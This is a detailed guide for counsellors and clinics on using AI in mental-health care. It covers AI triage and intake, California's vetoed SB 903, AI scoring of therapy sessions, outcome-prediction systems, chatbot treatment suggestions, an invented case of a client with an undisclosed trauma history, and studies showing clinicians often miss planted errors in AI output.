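Most small practices have no one on duty at night, so their software should immediately answer each message with a fixed reply. The reply should say that nobody is reading messages and give the numbers for emergency services and the crisis line (988 in the United States). A person should write it in plain language, because a sympathetic reply composed by AI could count as therapeutic communication and might suggest to the client that someone is there. A clinician should then read the night's messages before her first session.

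### A waiting list ordered by urgency

Software that reorders a waiting list based on what people wrote about their symptoms is doing triage. This can be hard to notice because the clinic's staff may see only a list of names in a new order.

The order also depends on how people write. Suppose one client fills a page with a vivid account of her panic, and another, who has lost his job and bought a gun, writes "not great lately". Software that infers urgency from the text could put her first. Moving any client up the list also makes someone else wait longer.

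The software should therefore flag people on the waiting list without reordering it. Any flag, or any proposal to move someone, should go to a licensed clinician who does intake. The clinician should review flags for possible danger immediately and other flags the same working day, and nobody's place should change until she decides. Someone should also contact each person on the list every few weeks, because a request that was accurate in March may be out of date by May.

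According to the Los Angeles Times' *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice* (2026), the National Union of Healthcare Workers complained to California regulators about Kaiser Permanente's alleged use of an automated algorithm in mental health triage. The complaint doesn't establish what the algorithm did. Starting in January, California's AB 1979 protects clinicians' judgment. It covers AI that helps decide when patients get care but exempts scheduling, so a clinic may be tempted to call its triage scheduling.

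### An intake assistant that asks about symptoms

An AI assistant can choose each intake question based on the previous answer, whereas an intake form has the same questions for everyone. If Daniel writes that he has panic attacks, the assistant may ask whether they wake him at night, then whether he avoids going out, then whether life feels worth living. Clinicians conduct assessments in much the same way, so the assistant has begun one even if the clinic bought it to collect insurance details.

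A clinic can avoid this by giving the assistant a fixed script. When a client volunteers symptoms, the assistant should stop asking questions, save the answer and tell the client when a person will be in touch. A licensed intake clinician should read the answer within one working day and before anyone assigns the client to a therapist or program. Answers about suicide, violence or abuse should go to the clinician on duty immediately, just as they would if they came in reply to a reminder.

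The clinic should also decide whether to ask about suicide at times when nobody will read the answer. The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, ends with a question about thoughts of being better off dead or hurting oneself. A client who reports such thoughts at 2 a.m. on Saturday may reasonably expect a response before Monday. The clinic could arrange weekend cover, give the questionnaire only when someone is on duty, or use the PHQ-8, which omits that question, and have a clinician ask it in person.

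Clients should also be able to reach a person instead of the assistant. California already requires clinics that use generative AI for messages about a patient's clinical information to include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a person, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026).

The best-known evidence on AI intake is about access to care. In *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot* (2024), Johanna Habicht and colleagues examined data on 129,400 patients of England's public talking therapy services. Referrals rose by 15% in services that adopted the chatbot and 6% in comparable services that did not, with particularly large increases among ethnic minority patients. Several of the researchers worked for Limbic, which makes the chatbot.

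The result suggests that some people who wouldn't have phoned a clinic will describe their problems to software. It doesn't show that software can judge who needs help first, because the study's main outcome was the number of referrals. If referrals rise but the number of therapists doesn't, the waiting list may grow, which makes accurate triage more important.

### The fight over SB 903

In SB 903, California legislators tried to settle how much of this work software may do alone. The bill defined triage or screening as assessing a person's concerns and symptoms to determine how urgently they need psychotherapy, or what kind or level they need. The June version barred AI from making that assessment. In July, the committee replaced the ban with a requirement that a licensed professional review and approve the result.

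The state's associations of psychologists, marriage and family therapists, and behavioral health providers co-sponsored the bill with the National Union of Healthcare Workers. The psychologists and family therapists argued that AI relies on statistical patterns and can't reliably recognize a crisis or the subtle cues that experienced clinicians notice. In the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, the union's policy director called for care based on a therapist's judgment rather than an algorithm's output. The Los Angeles Times reported that supporters also wanted to stop employers from replacing clinicians with software. This gives them a stake in the outcome but doesn't make their safety argument wrong.

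TechNet, which represents technology companies, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. TechNet's state director objected to a "clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that help people reach care faster, at a time when every county was short of behavioral health workers. The state's hospital and medical associations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. They told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that licensing law already prohibited psychotherapy by AI and that the bill would restrict screening and scheduling tools that direct patients to the right care. The telehealth companies Teladoc Health and TimelyCare took the same position. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences supported the July version on condition of further amendments.

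Legislators partly answered these objections, apparently in their last amendments on 21 August. The final text kept the approval rule that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had added, but exempted several tasks. AI could handle appointments and reminders without approval, and it could advise someone who expressed serious mental health concerns to talk to a licensed professional. It could also give a standardized questionnaire, score it and send the result to a clinician, provided it didn't use the answers to assess the person or decide how urgent their need was.

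So if Daniel scored 12 on the PHQ-9, software could have sent the score to his counselor. A clinician would have had to approve the result before software told Daniel that he had moderate depression or put him in a group program because of his score. Holland & Knight write that patients would also have had to consent before AI screened them, but the operative text required consent only for recording or transcribing a screening.

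Under the exemption, if Daniel reported thoughts of suicide on the last question, software that moved his form to the top of the counselor's inbox would arguably have used his answer to judge urgency, which it could not do without approval. A clinic could have avoided the problem by treating every form as urgent or by using a fixed rule that arguably didn't count as AI. Legislators surely didn't mean to delay such a warning, and a new bill should expressly allow software to give one.

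The Assembly passed the bill by 74 votes to 1, and the Senate agreed to the final version by 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). The press release from Padilla's office gives the Assembly vote as 71 to 4, perhaps because members changed or added votes afterwards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September.

In his veto message, quoted in National Law Review, Newsom objected that the bill would limit clinicians' use of tools, including by "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval". He also thought its definitions were broad enough to harm legitimate clinical tools not intended to replace psychotherapy. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he invited further work on preserving professional judgment without all of the bill's requirements.

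His objection to the screening rule was accurate but narrower than it might seem, because the final bill did not regulate scoring or forwarding. The remaining dispute was over whether software may act on a score before a clinician has seen it.

The case for letting software screen patients without a clinician approving each result rests on the shortage of clinicians. If a clinic screens 200 people a week and a clinician spends three minutes approving each result, she spends ten hours on approvals, enough time for about ten sessions. If she sees only the questionnaire and the score, she has no information that the software lacks, and by the fiftieth form she is probably approving results without thinking. To support the bill, Padilla's office cited a survey in which 80% of American Psychiatric Association members were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate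 training in AI. That finding also casts doubt on how much protection their approval would provide.

The case for approval is that a screening error may go unnoticed. If a scribe gets Daniel's note wrong, his counselor can notice because she knows him. If software sends a stranger to a self-help course because he played down his symptoms, he may never meet anyone who could notice. He won't complain either, since he doesn't know another result was possible. A later audit might find him, but by then he could have gone months without treatment. An employer with a long waiting list also has a reason to prefer software that finds few people in need of a therapist.

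Both arguments are good, but they apply to different results. If software sends someone to a clinician for an assessment, that clinician can correct a mistake, so prior approval adds little. If it sends someone to a lesser service, a later date or nowhere, a clinician should first look at the answers and phone the person if the answers are unclear. In the clinic with 200 screenings, if 150 people go on to a clinician, approving the other 50 takes two and a half hours. This would remove most of the bottleneck while protecting the people whom an error would hurt most. It would work less well where assessments are scarce, because the clinic then has to decide who gets one first.

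Padilla plans to reintroduce the legislation in the session that convenes on 7 December, according to National Law Review. Newsom leaves office in January (CBS News, *Newsom wraps up final legislative session ahead of California governor's office exit*, 2026), so his successor will probably decide whether a new version becomes law.

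## Using AI suggestions for counseling strategy

Treatment advice is harder to check than a note or a billing code. A counselor can tell whether the advice was good only from how the client does, and she never sees how the client would have done on another plan.

AI tools advise on counseling strategy in four ways. Some score a recorded session, some predict that a client isn't improving, some suggest an explanation or a technique, and some draft the whole treatment plan. The evidence for predicting progress is much better than for drafting plans, so a counselor shouldn't give every tool's advice the same weight.

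### Feedback on a recorded session

Supervisors seldom hear what their trainees say to clients. Rating a session properly often takes an expert longer than the session itself, so much of the feedback trainees get relies on their own account of what happened.

Software can rate every session. An early example, CORE-MI, scores motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that draws out a client's own reasons to change. *Attitudes Toward the Adoption of 2 Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Mental Health Tools* (2023) lists its six measures: empathy, the general spirit of the method, the ratio of reflections to questions, the share of questions that are open, the share of reflections that are complex, and adherence to the method. CORE-MI's developers used 1,825 sessions, 356 of which human raters had coded in detail, according to David Atkins's abstract in *Proceedings of the 4th Biennial Conference*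 (2017). Newer tools have replaced that technology with a language model, which is given the transcript and the rating scale.

In *Scaling Therapy Supervision*, Pillai, Roach and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on scoring recordings of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) for people with serious mental illness. For each of 60 yes-or-no items, such as whether the therapist set an agenda, the model picked out relevant passages, compared them with the criterion, and then gave a score. The team measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On 30 sessions, their preferred model reached a kappa of 0.46 with the human experts. Two experts who rated ten of the same sessions reached 0.71 with each other.

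The model also scored 102 sessions from a separate trial, in which some clients received CBT and others only supportive contact. The CBT sessions scored higher on all five skills the team compared, and significantly higher on four. This is encouraging, but distinguishing CBT from supportive conversation is much easier than distinguishing good CBT from mediocre CBT.

Mental health experts rated the model's written feedback 4.62 out of 5 for how easily a therapist could act on it, but they barely agreed on which of two versions of the feedback was better. The study didn't test whether therapists who received the feedback improved.

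A larger trial may answer that. *Enhancing the quality of cognitive behavioral therapy in community mental health* (Creed, Salama and colleagues, 2022) describes the plan for giving AI feedback to CBT therapists in community clinics. Five clinics, with 50 therapists and at least 1,875 clients, were to switch to the tool in random order, according to Veeva's *AI Based Fidelity Feedback to Enhance CBT*. A registry copy on Syfrah lists the trial as complete in January 2026. One of its main outcomes is weak because the same company's AI coaches the therapists and scores their sessions, so therapists could learn to say what raises the score. The depression and anxiety questionnaires that clients fill in at each session are a better test.

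A counselor who reads her scores knows things the transcript doesn't contain. Pillai's team worked from text alone, so the model couldn't hear tone of voice. It also had to infer whether a therapist was right to leave something out. If Daniel arrives shaking because a car nearly hit him, his counselor should probably skip the agenda, and a low score for structure that day isn't useful to her. She still needs his consent to record the session, and in Illinois she should turn off any feature that rates his mood as well as her technique.

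### Predicting that a client isn't improving

Clients can get worse in therapy without their therapist noticing. Routine outcome monitoring addresses this by having clients regularly fill in a short questionnaire and showing the results to the therapist. Newer versions also predict what the results should be.

Lutz, Schaffrath and colleagues (2023), in *Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy*, describe one such system, the Trier Treatment Navigator, which their German university clinic built. For each new client, it searches the clinic's archive for the most similar past clients and uses their scores to draw an expected curve. *Why do patients go off track?* explains how the system warns the therapist when a client's symptoms rise above a boundary. The system searches an archive of 1,234 people, calculates the boundary from the progress of only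 those similar clients who improved, and updates it every session from the sixth to the thirtieth.

The warning therefore means that a client is doing worse than similar people who got better. It doesn't mean that treatment will fail, and it contains no explanation of what has gone wrong.

More than 40 randomized trials have tested outcome feedback. Lutz and colleagues report that the latest meta-analyses found an effect of 0.14 to 0.15 standard deviations over usual treatment. This means a randomly chosen client whose therapist had feedback will be better off than one whose therapist didn't about 54% of the time. For clients at risk of treatment failure, the effect was 0.17 to 0.29. In one British trial with 2,233 participants, feedback helped about 8% more patients improve reliably, for roughly £15 extra per case.

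How the therapist responds to a warning seems to matter. *Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial* cites a meta-analysis in which feedback had an effect size of 0.33 for at-risk clients, and 0.49 when therapists also received tools for working out the problem. The Trier system offers such tools, including worksheets and videos, when a client's answers suggest suicidality or trouble with motivation, the working relationship, social support or emotional regulation.

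These figures may overstate the benefit. *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders*, a 2026 trial protocol, notes that many of the studies were too small or poorly designed, and that some measured success with questionnaires that were also part of the feedback. The Trier system's own randomized trial, *Prospective evaluation of a clinical decision support system in psychological therapy* (Schwartz, Deisenhofer and colleagues, 2021), found no overall effect of feedback among 538 clients, though feedback worked better when therapists found it useful. Still, a questionnaire takes a few minutes and the average effect is positive, so the case for using one is good even if the true benefit is small.

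Other models predict the outcome before treatment begins. *Prediction of Clinically Meaningful Improvement After Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (2026) used data on 1,790 patients with depression, panic disorder or social anxiety. Given one patient who would improve and one who wouldn't, the best model ranked them correctly about 75% of the time. A clinic could reasonably use such predictions to decide whom to watch closely, but they would be a poor basis for refusing anyone treatment, since the model would misrank about a quarter of these pairs.

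A counselor often knows why a score has risen. Daniel's anxiety, for example, may go up in the week he starts riding the bus again, which could be a sign of progress. But a counselor can nearly always find some explanation, and therapists tend to be too optimistic about their own cases. A sensible rule is for the counselor to raise every warning with the client at the next session, and to take the case to a colleague after two warnings in a row, even if she thinks she knows the reason.

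### Suggesting an explanation or a technique

A case formulation is a short account of how a client's problem began and what keeps it going. It guides the choice of technique, so an error in it can undermine the rest of the treatment. Some tools base their suggestions on past clients' results, while others, including the chatbots most therapists use, generate them as text.

The Trier system belongs to the statistical kind. It finds similar past clients, checks whether they did better when therapists concentrated on solving problems, on building motivation or on a mix of both, and recommends a strategy for the first ten sessions. Other models choose between whole treatments. Lutz and colleagues summarize four of these, with effects in standard deviations:

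| Choice of treatment | Patients used for the test | Benefit of getting the recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Two trauma therapies for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), UK | The 317 used to build the model | 0.40 |
| Three exposure-based programs for PTSD, Netherlands | The 149 used to build the model | 0.47 |
| CBT or psychodynamic therapy, Germany | 413 kept apart from model-building | 0.09, which could be chance (0.33 for the half with the strongest recommendations) |
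| CBT or person-centered therapy for depression, UK | 255 from a different setting | 0.21, which could be chance (0.38 for those with the strongest recommendations) |

The effects shrink when researchers test a model on patients whose data wasn't used to build it. A counselor whose vendor reports a large benefit should therefore ask which patients the company tested it on. It would also make sense for such software to withhold weak recommendations.

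In the Trier trial, one of the few to test recommendations on new clients as they arrived, clients did better by about 0.3 when therapists followed the recommended strategy. But therapists could overrule the system, so those who followed it may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. A recommendation for the first ten sessions also shouldn't determine the strategy in the twentieth. *Routine Outcome Monitoring and Clinical Feedback in Psychotherapy* describes a client for whom the same strategy had opposite effects at different stages of treatment.

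A chatbot's answers come from patterns in its training text, not from an archive of similar clients and their results. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed audit of these answers. The team gave 41 models 19 invented cases, including one of panic disorder, and collected 35,055 responses. Each case came in three versions, as a clinician, a relative or the client might describe it. The team also asked 29 of the models to rate every available treatment as a first choice, from -3 to +3.

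The models mostly recommended treatments that they also rated well, but the wording of the question made a considerable difference. When the team asked what the model would recommend, 8 of the 239 most common suggestions had an average rating below zero, compared with 136 of 777 when they asked whether there were any medications, therapies, procedures or apps to recommend. A counselor who asks "Is there an app for this?" is therefore more likely to get a poor suggestion than one who asks what might help.

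Many of the poorly rated suggestions came with conditions. For example, most responses that mentioned deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder reserved it for people for whom other treatments had failed. A clinician who skims the list for treatment names will miss the conditions that make the suggestions acceptable. The models also recommended consulting someone less often when responding to professionals (66% of responses) than to clients and relatives (95%).

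For a counselor, the audit's most important limit is that every clinician's description of a disorder named the diagnosis, so the models didn't have to work out what was wrong. Models readily recommended the stimulant lisdexamfetamine for binge-eating disorder but rated it below zero for bulimia, anorexia and bipolar disorder. A clinician who enters the wrong one of these diagnoses may get a confident and dangerous answer that would have been right for a different client. The audit also had no answer key, because experts often disagree about treatment, so it can't show whether clients would benefit from what the models recommend.

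Researchers are also trying to use language models for the formulation itself. *Testing the Utility of Using Large Language Models to Create Personalized Networks* (2025) is a proof-of-concept study on turning session transcripts into networks, which are diagrams of how a client's problems sustain one another. If Daniel's diagram has an arrow from poor sleep to panic, his counselor should ask him whether poor sleep leads to his panic, since the transcript may show only that he mentioned both.

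Suicide risk needs separate consideration. Flathers and colleagues note that researchers have concentrated on testing language models in tasks like suicide detection and diagnosis, where they can mark an answer right or wrong. A good score on such a test is little help in judging whether Daniel is safe this weekend. That depends on the tablets in his house, whether his sister is nearby and how he sounded when he said he was fine. If his counselor types "denies intent" and the model rates his risk as low, the rating only restates her own judgment. She can usefully ask the model which questions she has forgotten to put to him, but she shouldn't ask it for a risk level.

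### Drafting the treatment plan

A treatment plan sets out goals, techniques, a schedule and a way to measure progress. A language model drafts one by fitting the case summary or transcript into a template, much as a scribe drafts a note. The draft contains the same guesses as a chatbot's suggestions, but they look more settled once they have headings, target dates and a signature line.

The audit suggests that such drafts may contain too much. When asked an open question, models recommended an average of 11.8 interventions per case. Few clients could do a quarter of that, so the counselor has to choose two or three to make a plan, even if every item is defensible.

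She also knows what Daniel is likely to do. He works late on Thursdays, hates writing things down and agreed to the last set of exercises mainly to please her. An AI draft might ask him to keep a daily thought diary, which is standard in CBT, but he won't do it. Where the law requires a professional to approve AI-generated plans, as in Illinois and Colorado, this kind of knowledge makes her approval useful.

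### Weighing a suggestion

The following procedure is for formulations, techniques and plans. It draws on the research above, but no trial has tested the whole of it.

1. **Form a view and write it down before opening the tool.** Four sentences are enough: what keeps the problem going, what to try next, how sure the counselor is, and what would change her mind. She should also note anything that doesn't fit.

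2. **Ask for alternatives, and for evidence against her view.** She should first describe the client's symptoms and circumstances without saying what she thinks, because chatbots tend to agree with the person typing. It helps to leave out the diagnosis at first and add it later, to see how much of the answer depended on the label. Then she can give her own explanation and ask what would count against it and what information is missing.

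3. **Check each claim against the client's history and a clinical source.** For the history, that means going back to what the client said and when, since a summary may contain an assumption. For the treatment, it means a guideline, a manual or a review article, and not a second chatbot. In the audit, 47% of the responses about therapy called an option "evidence-based" and 26% called one the "gold standard", but they rarely cited a guideline body. Those phrases are no substitute for a reference.

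4. **Decide.** Keeping the original plan is a perfectly good result. If the sources don't settle the matter and a wrong choice could hurt the client, she should ask a colleague.

5. **Discuss the plan with the client.** He needs to know what the options are, what each would ask of him and why she prefers one. *Qualitative analysis of clinicians' perspectives* (2020) reports interviews with clinicians who used a decision aid for psychosis. They said it rarely changed what they decided, but it improved their reasoning and made it easier to go through the options with patients.

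6. **Record what she accepted, changed or rejected, and why.** One line for each is usually enough.

### A client with an undisclosed history

Miriam, another invented client, is a 36-year-old teacher who has had panic attacks for four months. Her doctor has found no physical cause. She is afraid she will suffocate, and she now avoids the dentist, the hairdresser and crowded shops. On her intake form, she ticked "no" beside past trauma.

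Nine years ago, a boyfriend choked her. She has never told anyone.

Miriam's counselor gives a language model a summary that includes "panic disorder" and "no trauma history", and asks what to do. The model suggests standard exposure exercises. Miriam would breathe through a thin straw to bring on breathlessness, learn that it passes, and then gradually return to the places she avoids.

This advice is reasonable for the person in the summary. But for Miriam, the straw could bring back the assault while she is in a closed room with someone encouraging her to keep going. She might well decide that therapy is dangerous and not return.

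A counselor who approves the suggestion without thinking might write:

> AI treatment suggestions reviewed and approved. Clinically appropriate for panic disorder. Begin exposure exercises next session, starting with straw breathing. Client agreeable.

The entry would read the same for any client with panic attacks, and nobody could tell from it what the counselor considered. Each statement in it may still be true, and a licensing board might even accept it as proof of review and approval.

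Suppose instead that she follows the procedure. Before opening the tool, she writes that Miriam fears suffocation and always leaves before she can find out that she is safe. She adds that she is puzzled because Miriam runs most mornings and gets thoroughly out of breath without panicking. Breathlessness alone can't be the trigger, then. But at the dentist and the hairdresser, someone stands over Miriam with their hands near her throat.

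The counselor asks the model what would count against her explanation. It lists several other possibilities, including a fear of enclosed spaces, a fear of choking on food and an earlier frightening event that involved Miriam's throat. When the counselor checks the history, she finds that "no trauma history" came only from a box Miriam had ticked on a form in the waiting room, with her husband beside her.

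At the next session, the counselor sees Miriam alone. She explains that the exercises can be upsetting for people who have been hurt, and asks whether anyone has ever hurt her or stopped her from breathing. She tells Miriam that she needn't give any details. Miriam says yes. Afterwards, the counselor writes:

> Before using AI, I was moderately confident that the client had a fear of suffocation, kept going by avoidance, but this didn't explain why running is fine for her and the dentist and hairdresser are not. The AI tool suggested standard exposure for panic, starting with straw breathing. When I asked it for other explanations, they included an earlier frightening event. "No trauma" came only from the intake form, so I asked her in person today, and she disclosed a past assault. She has no current contact with the person. I accepted the suggestion of a gradual return to avoided places,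 but moved it to later in treatment so that I can assess for PTSD first. I rejected straw breathing for now because of the disclosure. The client agrees with this plan and wants to start with the hairdresser. She does not want her husband told.

The entry takes about three minutes to write. It leaves out the details of the assault because insurers and other clinicians may read the progress note. The last line should affect who receives letters and billing statements, as well as the treatment.

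The counselor hasn't rejected exposure itself. Established treatments for PTSD use it too, and avoiding it altogether could leave Miriam stuck. The counselor has changed the order of treatment, how much control Miriam has over each exercise and what to watch for. If the counselor has no training in trauma, she should get a consultation or refer Miriam to someone who does.

Miriam might also have said no. People often need months before they tell a therapist something like this, and no procedure can force a disclosure. Even without knowing the history, a careful counselor would have had a reason to begin with an exercise that doesn't restrict breathing and to agree on a signal for stopping. These precautions would probably have reduced the harm.

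### Whether forming a view first helps

The reason to write down a view first is to prevent anchoring, the tendency for the first answer a person sees to pull later judgments toward it. If Miriam's counselor had read about straw breathing before she thought about the case, she might have spent her time on how to introduce the exercise, and the running would have seemed irrelevant.

An experiment with psychotherapy students offers some support. Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, had 25 students talk to AI-simulated clients over five weeks. After each conversation, the software randomly assigned the student one of four reviews, which asked about either particular remarks or the whole session, with or without AI feedback. Students rated the review most useful, at 5.90 out of 7, when they compared their own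 remarks with the AI's alternatives. Reviews of the whole session scored 4.61 without AI feedback and only 0.05 higher with it.

The feedback seemed to help mainly when students had their own answer beside it. In 17 completed comparisons, they blended the two versions ten times, took the AI's wording five times and kept their own twice. But the usefulness was self-reported, and students asked fewer strong questions in the next conversation after this kind of review. The study also didn't test showing students the AI's answer before they gave their own, so it supports active comparison more than any particular order.

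If a counselor with 25 clients spent fifteen minutes on the procedure for each of them every week, it would take her more than six hours a week. She would soon stop, or start writing her "first view" after reading the suggestion. It makes more sense to use the full procedure when she starts with a client, when treatment stalls and before a major change. Over fifteen sessions, that comes to perhaps 45 minutes per client.

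A more troubling reply is that her own view is an anchor too. Once she has written "avoidance maintains the panic", she may look for reasons to reject the alternatives and dismiss good advice. Therapists have biases that statistical tools can help correct, as *Data-Informed Case Formulation* argues, and Lutz and colleagues describe intuitive choices as depending partly on what the therapist likes or already knows how to do. If the clinician's judgment always takes precedence over the tool's suggestions, the tool can't help correct these biases.

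How much weight a counselor should give an AI suggestion depends on the tool's record. Trials support warnings about lack of progress, and these warnings are meant to correct counselors' optimism, so a counselor should act on one even when she disagrees with it. She can commit in advance, in writing, to changing the plan if Miriam's scores haven't fallen by session six. A chatbot's formulation has no comparable record, so her own knowledge of the client should count for more. Even then, writing down what would change her mind makes it harder to dismiss an alternative just because she considered it second.

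### Trainees and supervisors

Trainees have the most to gain from extra feedback but are the least able to tell when it is wrong. The trainee described earlier, who approved calm reassurance for a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder, needed a supervisor. Writing down her own view first would have helped little, because it would have matched the AI's suggestion.

Practice with simulated clients is a good place to start because no one gets hurt. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) reports a randomized study of more than 90 novices on an earlier version of the platform that Louie's students used. Novices who received AI feedback as they practiced improved in reflections by 3.6% and in questions by 6.6%. Practice alone did not produce these gains, which were modest and limited to single skills with simulated clients. Some of Louie's students also complained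 that the feedback became repetitive once they tried more advanced techniques.

The Colorado General Assembly exempted AI used in accredited or approved training programs if it serves only educational, administrative, simulation or training purposes and nobody presents it as a tool for use with clients. A licensed person must review or control any content about clinical decisions. A trainee who asks a chatbot about a real client's treatment is no longer just training, so the ordinary rules apply. Programs that want to score recordings of real sessions should get the client's consent instead of relying on the exemption.

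With real clients, a trainee should write her formulation first, then consult the tool if the clinic allows it, and bring both versions to supervision. The supervisor can ask her to explain the case without looking at either, because a polished formulation is no longer fair evidence that she understands her client. The supervisor should also ask which suggestions she rejected, since a trainee who has accepted every one for a month probably isn't weighing them, and one who has rejected them all may not be reading them.

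Session scores can help a supervisor decide what to listen to. If the software detects almost no open questions in the last fifteen minutes of a trainee's session, the supervisor can play those minutes and discuss what was happening. The supervisor shouldn't use the score as a grade. Pillai and colleagues warn against using their system to judge competence, employment or patient care without human review, and with agreement of 0.46 it would score many individual items incorrectly. Trainees who know a score affects their evaluation will also have a reason to ask open questions whether or not the client needs them.

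Progress data belong in supervision too. According to *The Use of Routine Outcome Monitoring in Clinical Supervision* (2026), the benefit of monitoring depends partly on whether clinicians can interpret the results and discuss them with a supervisor who understands them. A simple change would be to start the weekly meeting with the clients who have warnings. Trainees tend to bring cases they find interesting and may leave out a quiet client whose scores have been rising for a month.

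A supervisor should also set a firm rule that trainees take concerns about a client's safety to a clinician rather than a chatbot. If a trainee worries one evening that a client may hurt himself, her supervisor may not answer as quickly as a chatbot would. She needs the number of a clinician who will pick up, and permission to call even if the concern turns out to be unfounded.

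## Testing whether the clinician's review catches errors

The signature on a trainee's or licensed counselor's note shows who approved it and when, but not whether anyone read it. To find out whether review works, a clinic has to measure the catch rate, the share of errors that the reviewer finds and corrects.

### Why careful people approve wrong drafts

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the mistakes caused by automation bias into commission and omission errors. In a commission error, a psychologist follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, she fails to act because the software didn't prompt her. Clinicians in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* liked being prompted about assessments they had missed, such as risk. But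 a counselor who gets used to those prompts may start to assume she has covered everything when none appear.

Attention also drops when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for a tool among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a note is a different task, but a counselor whose last forty drafts were fine has a similar reason to stop looking for errors. Improving an AI scribe could therefore lower the share of errors that counselors catch, although fewer errors might still get through overall.

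Wrong sentences are harder to spot when they read well. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often turns a misheard phrase into nonsense, which readers notice, but an AI scribe's mistakes usually look like something a clinician would write. Sarah Preum, who worked on an analysis of more than 146,000 patient message conversations, told Patient Care Online in *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) that AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent text worsens automation bias but found no studies that tested this directly.

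A heavy workload can make clinicians more likely to accept an AI tool's output or more likely to reject it. *SimClinician* (2025) cites research in which physicians under cognitive load were more likely to reject an algorithm's advice. A tired counselor can ignore a treatment suggestion without creating more work for herself, but if she rejects a draft note, she has to write one herself. Heavy workloads are therefore more likely to make her accept bad notes than bad suggestions.

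Approving notes in batches makes errors harder to catch. A counselor who reviews eight drafts at the end of the day has to remember eight sessions, and details from one client's session may seem familiar in another's note. If the software has an "approve all" button, she may approve the drafts without opening them.

### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can test clinicians' review by putting known errors into AI output and counting how many the clinicians correct. In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 of the 20 missed the error in each faulty draft, and only one physician addressed all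 four, yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

This result applies most directly to a counselor who approves an AI-drafted reply to a client. She should catch more errors in notes, because she can compare them with her memory of the session. But more than a fifth of the drafts in the experiment were wrong, so if rare errors are harder to catch, the physicians had an advantage over someone reviewing notes from a scribe that makes few errors. The experiment also included only four faulty drafts, so the exact catch rate depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose.

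Physicians trained to evaluate AI output still seem to be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

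The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping the other physicians. The result also doesn't show that physicians with a faulty tool do worse than physicians with none. In counseling, the closest equivalent is a clinician asking a chatbot to explain a puzzling case.

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) compared decisions made with and without AI advice. Nearly 89% of the 220 participants were psychiatrists. They chose antidepressants for invented patients, sometimes with a recommendation that the researchers had made to look like software output. Five experts had scored each drug from 0 for a poor choice to 1 for the best. Participants averaged 0.357 on their own, 0.384 with correct advice and 0.299 with incorrect advice. Only the loss from incorrect advice was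 statistically significant, so the gain from correct advice may have been chance.

Explanations didn't protect the clinicians from wrong recommendations. When a wrong recommendation came with four facts from the patient's history that supposedly supported it, their average score fell to 0.262. Participants were also about as confident in their choices after bad advice as after good advice, so feeling unsure isn't a reliable warning for a counselor. They often ignored the recommendations, which protected them from some bad advice but also made them miss a lot of good advice. The simulated software would have scored 0.667 alone, almost twice what the clinicians achieved with it.

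*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the largest effect, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

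These percentages come from reading scans and wouldn't transfer to therapy notes. But the experiment shows how quickly a reviewer can come to trust a tool after a short run of good output, such as a counselor might see in her first week with a decent scribe. It is also a reason to think that even the most senior person in a clinic may need testing.

Automation bias is stronger when output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. That would make treatment suggestions riskier than notes. The same review cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI support increased the probability of an accurate decision about tenfold, while incorrect support reduced accuracy to well below what they achieved without AI. So whether a tool helps overall depends on how often it is wrong as well as on who reviews it.

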